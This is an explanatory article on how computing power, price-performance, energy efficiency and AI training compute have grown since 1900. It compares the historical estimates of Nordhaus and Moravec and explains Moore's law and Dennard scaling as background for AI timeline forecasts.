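# The growth of computing power and data since 1900, and what it implies for AI timelines

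## What "computing power" means and how its growth is measured

Computing power is the rate at which a person or a machine carries out calculations. In 1900 clerks still did much of the world's arithmetic by hand, some with the help of mechanical adding machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought roughly two trillion times as much computation in 2006 as it did when people calculated with pencil and paper.

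Cheap computation made present-day artificial intelligence (AI) possible. Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a vast body of examples, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic in a leading training run has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Models trained with more computation have generally performed better. Forecasters have therefore used the growth of computing to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is commonly defined as matching people across most intellectual work. People in the field call these estimates AI timelines.

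Much of the confusion in these forecasts comes from the term "computing power," which can mean the computation a dollar buys, the total capacity of the world's machines, or the computation used to train one AI model. All three have grown exponentially, but at such different rates that mistaking one for another could make a forecast wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 within ten years.

### Amounts, speeds and prices

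The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of computation, also called "compute", while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure its speed. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about two weeks to train in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that the same training run would take less than two hours on Colossus, a much later machine built by the company xAI. Both runs use the same number of FLOP, but Colossus performs them at least 168 times as fast.

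Operations also differ in size. A chip can usually perform more operations per second on short numbers (8 bits, or binary digits, long) than on long ones (32 bits), so a speed means little without the number format. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, count as about 2.3 million.

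These peak figures come from specification sheets. The share of the peak that a real job reaches depends on the software, the memory and the connections between chips, and it can change quickly. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw chip capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

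Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024) gives it in FLOP/s per dollar for graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip. Analysts can use the chip with the best price-performance on sale each year, or they can divide the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the total amount buyers spent, as Epoch AI does for AI chips. The second method gives an average, which is lower than the figure for the best chip.

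Economists often also estimate what it costs to use a machine. Nordhaus assumes that the owner bears 10 per cent of the price each year in interest and another 10 per cent in depreciation, and runs the machine for 2,000 hours a year. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before electricity and other running costs. Someone who ran it day and night would pay less than a quarter of that per hour. If the assumptions stay the same from year to year, they affect the level of the capital cost but not its rate of decline.

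Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule or, equivalently, FLOP/s per watt. It has grown more slowly than the machines' performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) draws on data covering more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while their power requirements doubled. Efficiency therefore improved by only about 25 per cent a year, and the rest of the growth came from using more electricity.

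Total installed capacity is the combined speed of all the machines in existence. It is a stock, and quarterly chip shipments are a flow into it, so it would grow even if sales held steady. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative sales of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, though some of those chips may not yet be running or may already have worn out.

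Training compute, finally, is the total FLOP that go into one training run. It is a product of four things: the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. This is why it can grow so much faster than price-performance. Better chips help, but a developer can also buy more of them and run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Spending has done more. Epoch AI has the cost of training rising 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49 times, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth in training compute. (The match is a little lucky, since the figures do not all cover the same years.)

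A leading developer's computing power can similarly grow faster than the world total if the developer takes a larger share of it, but that share can't rise indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how fast the whole industry can make chips.

### Converting one growth rate into another

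Authors state the same growth in at least four ways, and a reader needs to be able to move between them. Suppose a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *g*^*t*. From this the other forms follow:

- Orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year = log₁₀ *g*.
- Doubling time in years = log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g*, or 0.301 divided by the orders of magnitude per year.
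- Logarithmic growth rate = ln *g*, the natural logarithm of the annual factor.

For training compute, *g* is 5 and its base-10 logarithm is 0.699, so the doubling time is 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. For AI chip performance per dollar, *g* is 1.49 and its logarithm is 0.173, so the doubling time is 1.7 years. The table also includes the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which according to Epoch AI grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

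| | Annual factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Natural-log rate | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.61 | 1.4 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 0.40 | 5.8 years |
| Moore's law | 1.41 | 2 years | 0.15 | 0.35 | 6.6 years |

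The small difference between the annual factors in the first and third rows compounds quickly. Ten years at 1.49 times a year multiplies a quantity by 54, while ten years at 5 times a year multiplies it by almost ten million. Even if neither rate lasts that long, using one in place of the other could cause a large error.

Measuring growth in orders of magnitude per year is convenient because the rates can be added instead of multiplied. The product above, 3.5 × 1.49, becomes 0.54 + 0.17 = 0.71. Analysts also use this scale when they say that a factor accounts for a given share of growth. For example, Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48 per cent of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips. Those percentages are shares of the logarithm of total growth.

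Readers most often go wrong with percentages. Growth of 100 per cent a year is a doubling, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so economists who work in logarithmic rates, as Nordhaus does throughout, write it as 69 per cent. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also give logarithmic rates as percentages, but in base 10, so their figures must be multiplied by 2.3 to compare them with his. They put the average decline in the cost of computing on ordinary processors at 19.5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2005, while Nordhaus has price-performance improving by an average of 45 per cent a year from 1945 onwards. These figures describe the same pace, not a slowdown of more than half, because 19.5 × 2.3 is 45. Both amount to growth of about 57 per cent a year in the everyday sense.

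When the amount of computation a dollar buys rises by some percentage, the price of computation falls by a smaller percentage. If a dollar buys twice as much computation, the price of a given computation has fallen by 50 per cent. The 49 per cent annual growth in chip performance per dollar is equivalent to a 33 per cent annual fall in price.

### Straight lines and bends on a logarithmic chart

On an ordinary chart, anything that grows exponentially for long enough looks nearly flat until a steep rise at the end. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same number. In the chart of AI training compute in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, for instance, each unit of height is a factor of ten.

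Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart. If a quantity starts at *A* and is multiplied by *g* each year, its logarithm after *t* years is log *A* + *t* × log *g*. This is the equation of a straight line whose slope, log *g*, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, so a steeper line means faster growth.

An upward bend means that the growth rate is itself rising: the quantity doubles in two years, say, then in eighteen months, then in a year. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested for this in six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. In all six the statistics ruled out a plain exponential, while growth with shrinking doubling times remained consistent with the data. A downward bend means that the growth rate is falling. The quantity itself may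 still be rising very fast, and it shrinks only if the line actually slopes down. (Charts of the *cost* of computing run the other way, so there a slowdown appears as a falling line that flattens out.)

Bends in a fitted trend depend partly on where the line is allowed to change slope. Coyle and Hampton fitted connected straight lines to the cost of computing, with joints at 2005 and 2015, and found a slower decline after each joint. When they moved the joints to 2006, 2013 and 2017 as a check, the same data showed the decline almost stopping in the years before 2017 and then picking up again. A single straight line can also hide changes in the rate. The 49 per cent annual improvement in price-performance for AI chips is an average over twelve quarters. Epoch AI notes that price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then improved at a rate close to doubling each year as buyers switched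 to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The series is so short that the range of uncertainty is wide, from 36 to 66 per cent.

### Putting unlike machines on one scale

An adding machine of 1909 could add up a column of figures and do little else. No single test covers both that machine and a modern processor, so researchers usually build a long series by joining different tests into a chained index. They find a machine with results on both an old test and a new one, and use the ratio of its two scores to convert results from one test to the other.

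Coyle and Hampton did this with the tests of SPEC, a consortium of computer makers that periodically revises its suite of benchmark programs. One Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 suite and 9.86 on the 2017 suite. To convert any 2017 score to 2006 terms, they divided it by 9.86 and multiplied it by 83. A computer that scored 19.72 on the 2017 suite, twice the Cisco server's score, therefore gets twice 83, or 166. They linked earlier suites in the same way, back to the 1992 suite.

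The method assumes that if one computer is twice as fast as another on the new test, it would also be twice as fast on the old one, which is never quite true. SPEC warns that no formula converts results between its 2000 and 2006 suites for all systems. Newer tests make heavier demands on memory, so Coyle and Hampton expect the gap between old and new computers to shrink when they convert scores back to older tests. Their matches were also imperfect, because one of the linking machines ran different operating systems on different tests. Errors multiply along the chain, so if three links were each 20 per cent too high, the final result would be 73 per cent too high.

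Even benchmarks from the same year can give different rates of progress. Nordhaus compared two sets of office-software benchmarks on 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999. Both ranked the machines similarly by speed, but one showed improvement of 38 per cent a year and the other 24 per cent. The choice of measure matters more over longer periods. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. Over sixty years, that is a difference of nearly three orders of magnitude.

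Nordhaus checked whether his own chained index had drifted. A colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, and the times implied that it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The chained index gave a figure of 410 billion. The two figures are impressively close for such a long chain, but the check covers only addition and multiplication, which people could always do. Tasks that no early machine could attempt have no early performance to compare with, and Nordhaus suspects that his index, if anything, understates the progress.

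The evidence quickly becomes sparser and less reliable further back in time. According to Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), SPEC worked on paper at the time of its 1992 suite and has no electronic record of the results, so researchers depend on copies kept by other groups. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023) gathers 1,306 results for those decades, but they come from four different methods of estimating performance, with only some machines in common. For the years before 1940, Nordhaus found performance data on 32 technologies but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the earliest machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

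An error of a factor of three, or about half an order of magnitude, matters little in a record that spans twelve orders of magnitude. It matters more for smaller gains within that record. Nordhaus puts the entire gain from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten, and an error of three would be about half of that on a logarithmic scale.

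## Clerks, calculators and tabulating machines, 1900 to 1945

Offices did not buy calculating machines in quantity until the 1890s. Nordhaus estimates that fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the industry took off in the 1870s, so clerks did most arithmetic by hand. Early machines were also awkward to use. The arithmometer, the first to sell in any numbers, was as big as an upright piano. Nordhaus tried a variant of it for an hour and gave up without completing an addition.

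Machines then took over much of the work, but historians of computing disagree about how quickly the machines improved before electronics. This matters for forecasts because some forecasters argue that computing has improved exponentially for more than a century, through several changes of technology. If so, the growth does not depend on any one technology and could outlast the silicon chip.

### Keys, cards and relays

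The keyboard adding machine grew out of designs by Dorr Felt and William Burroughs in the mid-1880s. It had a grid of keys, with a column for each decimal place. The operator keyed in a number, and wheels inside the machine added it to a running total. Nearly every commercial machine before the Second World War was built only for addition, so operators had to multiply by repeated addition.

In 1909 the Burroughs company published a test of a clerk who earned eight dollars a week. He took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand, but only a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which made him six times as fast. Burroughs sold the machines, so the figure may be too high.

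The saving in money was a little smaller. If the clerk worked 2,000 hours a year, he cost about 21 cents an hour. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an early draft of Nordhaus's study, lists a Burroughs Model 9 at $359 in 1905. With an annual capital charge of a fifth of its price, the machine cost less than four cents an hour. Clerk and machine together cost 17 per cent more than the clerk alone and did six times the work, which cut the cost of an addition by a factor of about five. Most of the remaining cost was the clerk's wage, and there was a limit to how fast he could key in figures.

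A contest in Tokyo in 1946 showed how much still depended on the operator. The US Army's most expert operator of the electric calculator in Japan competed with an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. The addition test was to add 50 numbers of three to six digits each. The abacus user averaged 75 seconds and the calculator operator 120, and the abacus user won four of the five contests. Nordhaus notes that the test involved about as many digits as the Burroughs column of 1909, which the clerk and his machine had supposedly finished in 90 seconds. On that admittedly loose comparison, nearly four decades had brought no gain in adding speed at all. (Few people could match the champion. From Japanese licensing examinations of the 1950s, Nordhaus infers that an abacus user with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10 per cent faster than someone working by hand.)

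Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US government used for the 1890 census, let clerks enter data once and reuse it for every count. Clerks punched each person's details into a card with 288 hole positions, and an operator then pressed a grid of metal pins onto the card. Pins that passed through holes closed electrical circuits, some of which moved a counter forward by one. The reference article *Tabulating machine* describes 40 counters, each able to count to 9,999. Another signal opened a box in a sorter, and the operator dropped the card into it, ready for the next count.

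Nordhaus reports that the government tested the tabulator on 10,491 cards in 1889, which took five and a half hours, or about two seconds per card. The machine could only count. In 1896 Hollerith introduced a model that could add numbers punched on the cards, and one that fed the cards automatically followed in 1900. By 1907 an adding tabulator could do three additions a second, ten times as fast as a keyboard machine.

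The last important machines before electronics used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Engineers at Bell Labs and Harvard built relay calculators, as did Konrad Zuse in Germany. They were not especially fast. The Harvard Mark I of 1944 did 3.3 additions a second, barely more than the tabulator of 1907, and took about six seconds to multiply two numbers. But the Mark I and Zuse's Z3 could read a list of commands and carry them out in order, whereas an office calculator needed an operator to enter every step.

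The table uses data from Nordhaus's draft. The last two columns show each machine's overall computing power, and its computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, as multiples of the figures for hand calculation.

| Machine | Additions per second | Multiplications per second | Power (by hand = 1) | Power per dollar (by hand = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with pencil and paper | 0.07 | – | 1 | 1 |
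| Hollerith tabulator, 1890 | 0.53 (cards counted) | – | 10 | 2 |
| Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Adding tabulator, 1907 | 3 | 0.05 | 54 | 18 |
| IBM Type 601, 1933 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 38 | 7 |
| Marchant Model M, 1935 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Bell Labs Model I, 1939 | 10 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Zuse Z3, 1941 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 69 | 12 |
| Harvard Mark I, 1944 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 89 | 1.1 |

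The Harvard Mark I was 89 times as powerful as a clerk, but so expensive that it did hardly more arithmetic per dollar. Even that may be an overestimate, since the draft uses a price of $200,000 and another source gives $500,000. The Z3 looks far cheaper, partly because its listed price leaves out the labour of Zuse, who built it himself.

### Nordhaus's scale and the break of 1944

Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and set the power of hand calculation at 1. A person has roughly one unit of computing power if they can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. His draft had allowed ten seconds for the addition and two minutes for the multiplication. The assumed speed of hand calculation thus rose by almost half between the draft and the published article, which gives some idea of how approximate the early figures are.

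For the early machines he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who treated a calculator as a producer of information. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a random nine-digit number about 30. A machine's power is the information that it delivers per second. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the formula is:

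(6 + log₂ memory + word length) ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The first part estimates the information in one operation. Word length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the machine handles. The second part is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The 1905 Burroughs took about 3.3 seconds to add and 50 to multiply, so its average was (7 × 3.3 + 50) ÷ 8, or about 9 seconds. Multiplication accounts for two thirds of that time, although it is only one operation in eight.

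The formula doesn't count a machine's ability to work through a list of commands unattended, so it probably undervalues the relay machines. It seems to track adding speed well, though. Nordhaus found that between 1900 and 1978 his index grew at very nearly the same rate as the number of additions per second.

The cost of computing here includes an estimate of operating costs as well as the usual charge for interest and depreciation. Computing improved by about 3 per cent a year between the era of hand calculation and the 1940s, probably close to productivity growth in the economy as a whole. The best machines before the Second World War were between 10 and 100 times as fast as a person.

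Then the trend changes abruptly. Nordhaus dated the break with a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given year fit the data better than a single trend. The best-fitting year was 1944, but it was not clearly a better fit than the years on either side. His draft had placed the break at 1940 because it allowed the trend to change only at the start of a decade.

He also switched from Moravec's formula to a more elaborate one around the war years, but raw adding speeds suggest that this change didn't create the break. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, did 5,000 additions a second in 1946, about 1,500 times as many as the Harvard Mark I two years before. No plausible change of formula could account for a jump that large.

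### A thousandfold or a few-fold gain

Moravec (1998) himself estimated much faster growth before the war. In the caption to a graph of 150 computers in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, he writes that mechanical and electromechanical calculators had made calculation a thousand times as fast as manual methods between 1900 and 1940. That is about ten doublings, which would mean one every four years, or 17 per cent a year in the logarithmic rates that Nordhaus uses. At Nordhaus's 3 per cent, the gain over the same forty years would be a factor of 3.3.

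The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later plotted the computing power that $1,000 could buy as one unbroken curve across the twentieth century. His chart adds little independent support because its source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's computer data and one of Moravec's books.

Some of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Moravec compares the machines of 1940 with hand calculation, but by 1900 offices could already buy machines several times as fast as a clerk. Spreading the one-time switch from clerk to machine over forty years makes it look like steady growth. Nordhaus's 3 per cent also includes that switch. In Nordhaus's draft, the power of typical machines grew by only 2 per cent a year between about 1900 and about 1940.

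The record looks even worse when price is included. In the same comparison, computing power per dollar fell by 0.6 per cent a year, although computing became cheaper relative to wages, by 1.5 per cent a year. Moravec's caption refers to the speed of calculation, but his graph plots speed per $1,000. These can differ widely, as with the Harvard Mark I, which greatly improved speed but barely improved speed per dollar.

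The choice of machines also matters, because machines on sale at the same time differed widely in computing per dollar. In the draft's data, a Victor adding machine of 1919 provided 25 times as much as an IBM tabulator of the same year. The chart has so few machines that including or omitting one or two can change the slope.

Even the best machines of each period, which are arguably what an account of technological progress should follow, show no steady growth in Nordhaus's draft. No machine in his list beat the power of the 1907 adding tabulator until the Z3 in 1941, and none beat its power per dollar until the Atanasoff–Berry Computer, an experimental vacuum-tube machine, in 1942. If both records had doubled every four years, they would have risen several hundredfold in that time.

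Nordhaus and Moravec also rate similar machines very differently. Nordhaus kept some of Moravec's ratings in the draft where he had nothing better. By those ratings, the IBM tabulator of 1919 was about as powerful as one clerk, and a Monroe calculator of 1911 was 60 per cent as powerful. Yet Nordhaus, working from historical records, put the 1907 adding tabulator at 54 clerks. Low ratings for the early machines make the later rise steeper. Moravec's figures rise 19-fold between the Monroe and Zuse's Z2 of 1939, doubling about every six and a half years.

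Nordhaus's ratings are easier to believe than Moravec's. He went back to the original sources because, he complained, Moravec's data came with little documentation and some figures were wrong. It is also hard to see why an office would pay for a calculator slower than its clerk.

Moravec may also have rated the clerk lower than Nordhaus did. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives only an upper limit for a person's general calculating ability, a millionth of a MIPS (a million instructions per second). Nordhaus's draft puts it at about 0.04 millionths of a MIPS, which fits that limit, but so would a much lower figure. The first machine in the draft to reach a thousand times the power of Nordhaus's clerk was Colossus, the British code-breaking computer, in 1943. Colossus was electronic, so it isn't evidence of progress in mechanical calculators.

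Nordhaus's data have many faults. In his draft, he rates the 1935 Marchant about a third below the 1905 Burroughs, even though it added just as fast and multiplied five times as fast, because he applied different formulas to the two machines. For the 1919 Victor, he used a standard speed that a 1940 trade guide gave for a whole class of adding machines. His price for Zuse's first computer, the 1938 Z1, is what it cost to rebuild the machine decades later. He trusts the figures for only 12 of his early devices.

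### Whether growth was exponential before electronics

The errors would have to be very large for the thousandfold figure to be right as a measure of how much machines improved. Estimates for an early machine can differ by a factor of three. If Nordhaus's figure for 1900 were that much too high and his figure for 1940 that much too low, the true gain would be nine times what he reports. Over forty years, that adds ln 9 ÷ 40, or 5.5 percentage points, to the annual rate, raising it from 3 per cent to 8.5 per cent, half the rate implied by Moravec's claim. This assumes that Nordhaus is broadly right about the tabulators, on which he and Moravec differ by much more than a factor of three.

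Errors in the opposite direction would eliminate the improvement. Nordhaus's draft estimates that the real cost of computing rose by 1.5 per cent a year before 1940, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A trend of zero also fits those data fairly well, so they do not show whether price-performance improved.

There is also little reason to think that the growth was exponential. The record fits a few separate jumps at least as well, first from the clerk to the adding machine and then to the adding tabulator, followed by a plateau of more than thirty years. On a logarithmic chart with only a handful of uncertain points, a straight line through those jumps could hide the plateau. The evidence that exponential growth survives a change of technology therefore has to come mainly from after the mid-1940s.

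Total computing power grew much faster than the quality of the machines. Nordhaus estimates that the United States had about 0.001 units of computing power per hour worked in 1900 and about one unit by the middle of the century, where one unit is the work of a clerk who does nothing but sums. That is a doubling roughly every five years. The mid-century figure includes some electronic machines, but the expansion began well before them. Nordhaus's admittedly fragmentary data suggest that calculating equipment's share of the country's capital was about twenty times as large in 1945 as in 1900. Offices had bought many more machines, most of them not much better than earlier ones.

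## Electronic computers and the integrated circuit, 1945 to 2004

The cost of computing fell exponentially for six decades after the first electronic computers. It kept falling as engineers replaced the vacuum tube with the transistor and then learned to make whole circuits on one piece of silicon. This is the best evidence that growth in computing power can outlast a particular technology, but it is limited because the last such change was over by the early 1970s. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the next three decades came from refining one basic design, the silicon microprocessor.

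### From vacuum tubes to microprocessors

A relay moves a piece of metal every time it switches, so it can't switch very fast. In a vacuum tube, a voltage controls a stream of electrons and nothing heavier has to move. ENIAC, which the US War Department announced in February 1946, owed its great speed to vacuum tubes.

ENIAC's operators had to reset switches and cables by hand to give it a new problem. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer that would keep its program in memory along with the data, so it could start a new job as soon as someone loaded the program. Nearly all later computers follow this design.

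Vacuum tubes still limited the size of computers because they ran hot, and heat made them fail. If each part fails once in 10,000 hours on average, a machine with 10,000 parts fails about once an hour. Designers therefore had good reason to save power. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, think designers cared more about reliability and speed than about the electricity bill.

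The transistor, invented in 1947, does the tube's job in a small piece of solid semiconductor. Manufacturers brought it into computers between 1953 and 1956. Logic circuits built from separate transistors used about a tenth of the power of tube circuits. The changeover was uneven, and the most efficient computers of 1959 to 1961 did about 100 times as much computation per unit of electricity as the least efficient.

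Each transistor was still a separate part that manufacturers had to make, package and wire to the others. Every joint added to the cost and could fail. An integrated circuit avoids most of this work because the factory forms the components and their wiring together on one silicon chip. Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that complete circuits in the Apollo programme were as reliable as the best individual transistors. Builders could therefore put many more components into a machine without making it break down more often.

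Even then, a computer's processor needed many chips, and signals had to travel between them. Intel put a whole processor on one chip, the 4004, in 1971. A factory could now make one general-purpose processor for many buyers, and any improvement in chip-making directly improved cheap computers.

### What Moore predicted in 1965 and 1975

Moore's law began as a forecast about cost. Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, argued that at any given time a certain number of components per circuit minimizes the cost per component. Simple circuits need about the same silicon and packaging regardless of how many components they contain, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. Beyond a certain size, defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit.

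That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason it would not keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. His figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ten doublings of 50 give 51,200 rather than 65,000, and his estimate of about 1,000 components for 1970 implies growth by a factor of only 1.8 a year. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that precision had not been important and that he had wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

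By 1975 he had co-founded Intel. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, looked at where the growth had come from. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years, and he split this into three factors:

- Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20.
- Finer lines and spaces had contributed a factor of 32.
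- What he called circuit and device cleverness had contributed a factor of about 100, largely because designers wasted less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components.

Cleverness thus accounted for 42 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, but Moore thought that it could add another factor of four at most. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the old pace. Those two factors had together multiplied the number of components by 640 in sixteen years, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore's forecast was a little more cautious than that. He wrote that by the end of the decade the number of components might double every two years.

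Neither paper gives a doubling time of 18 months, and Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." The figure came from David House, a colleague at Intel, who was talking about speed and allowed for faster clocks (the signals that pace a processor's steps) as well as more components. Even Nordhaus attributes the 18-month figure to Moore. Koomey and colleagues consider it accurate for the performance of microprocessor-based computers. Over ten years, a quantity grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 12 months, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

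In the 1965 paper, Moore also expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth within five years, which implies that the number of components per dollar would double every 18 months.

Chip companies later treated the forecast as a timetable. By 1997 Moore was calling it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to keep up with the predicted rate to remain competitive and so paid for the research needed to do it. Intel was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research and development, roughly a tenth of the industry's total. Advances that engineers had once made almost casually now took teams of PhDs. Mollick (2006) is sceptical of the law's reputation as a "stable ruler", given that Moore halved the predicted rate within ten years. A trend that people work this hard to maintain also reflects how much they are willing to spend, and extrapolating it assumes that they will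 keep spending.

### Dennard scaling step by step

Moore noticed in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave the exact rules, now called Dennard scaling, for the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern digital chips. The devices it described had dimensions of about one micrometre, at a time when the most complex commercial chips had lines five micrometres wide. Fitting more transistors onto a chip would have been of little use if the heat had destroyed it, so The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes Dennard scaling as necessary for Moore's law, though not sufficient.

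Suppose an engineer divides all the dimensions of a transistor and its wiring by a factor *k*, and divides the voltage by *k* as well. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and the device works much as before. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of *k* from one generation of chips to the next. The other changes follow:

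1. The transistor is 1/*k* as long and 1/*k* as wide, so it takes up 1/*k*² of the area. With *k* = 1.4 that is about half, and twice as many transistors fit on the chip.
2. To switch, the transistor must move an amount of charge equal to the capacitance of its wiring (the charge that the wiring holds per volt) times the voltage. Shorter wires cut the capacitance by *k*, and the voltage also falls by *k*, so the charge falls by *k*². The current falls only by *k*. The switching time is charge divided by current, so it falls by *k*, and the chip can run 1.4 times as fast.
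3. The energy for each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. It falls to 1/*k* × 1/*k*² = 1/*k*³, or 36 per cent of its old value.
4. Power per transistor is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second, or 1/*k*³ × *k* = 1/*k*². Each transistor uses about half as much power as before, even though it runs faster.
5. Each unit of area now holds *k*² as many transistors, and each uses 1/*k*² as much power. Power per unit of area therefore does not change.

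| | Change | One generation (*k* = 1.4) | Five generations (*k* = 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × *k*² | × 2 | × 29 |
| Speed | × *k* | × 1.4 | × 5.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ *k*³ | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 156 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ *k*² | ÷ 2 | ÷ 29 |
| Power per unit of area | none | × 1 | × 1 |

A chip of a given size can thus do 2.7 times as much switching per second in each generation, with no extra heat.

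Real chips did not follow the rules exactly. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that chips would work with the rest of the system. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales, power per unit of area rises by *k*². Dimensions shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5 over those years, which would have raised power density 16-fold by this calculation. According to the National Research Council, power density kept rising even after manufacturers began to lower the voltage again. The rules finally failed around 2004, when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to size.

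### Computation per unit of electricity

Under Dennard scaling, computing should become more energy-efficient as well as faster. If a generation lasts two years, the number of switches per unit of energy should double about every 16 months. Koomey and colleagues measured how fast efficiency improved by matching speeds from Nordhaus's index with measured power use at full load. They added 36 machines that were not in the index and left out any machine whose power use nobody had measured, because a guess would have introduced too much error.

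Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, a gain of roughly a trillionfold. For personal computers, the doubling time from 1981 was 1.49 years, or about 18 months. This is fairly close to the ideal 16 months, given that disk drives and power supplies also use electricity and may not have improved as fast as the processor.

But efficiency had improved even faster with vacuum tubes, doubling every 1.35 years from 1946 to 1958. It jumped again with the switch to transistors, then improved more slowly while computers used separate transistors. Smaller tubes and lower currents account for some of the early gains. Dennard scaling cannot explain those gains, since nobody was yet shrinking transistors on silicon.

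The data describe only computers running at full load, which servers in ordinary business use did just 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Machines from the same year could also differ in efficiency by a factor of two or three, which could distort the rate of change measured over a few years.

The speed of a personal computer doubled every 1.45 years, almost exactly as fast as its energy efficiency. A new machine therefore used about as much power as an old one, and total electricity use depended mainly on how many were in use. Koomey and colleagues estimate that this number doubled about every four years between 1985 and 2008. If the average age of the machines stayed about the same, their total computing capacity doubled roughly every 13 months (0.69 plus 0.25 doublings a year).

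### The falling cost of computing

The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into halving times and ordinary percentages.

| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve | Ordinary fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.9 years | 31% |
| The 1970s alone | 22% | 3.2 years | 20% |
| After 1980 | 64% | 1.1 years | 47% |
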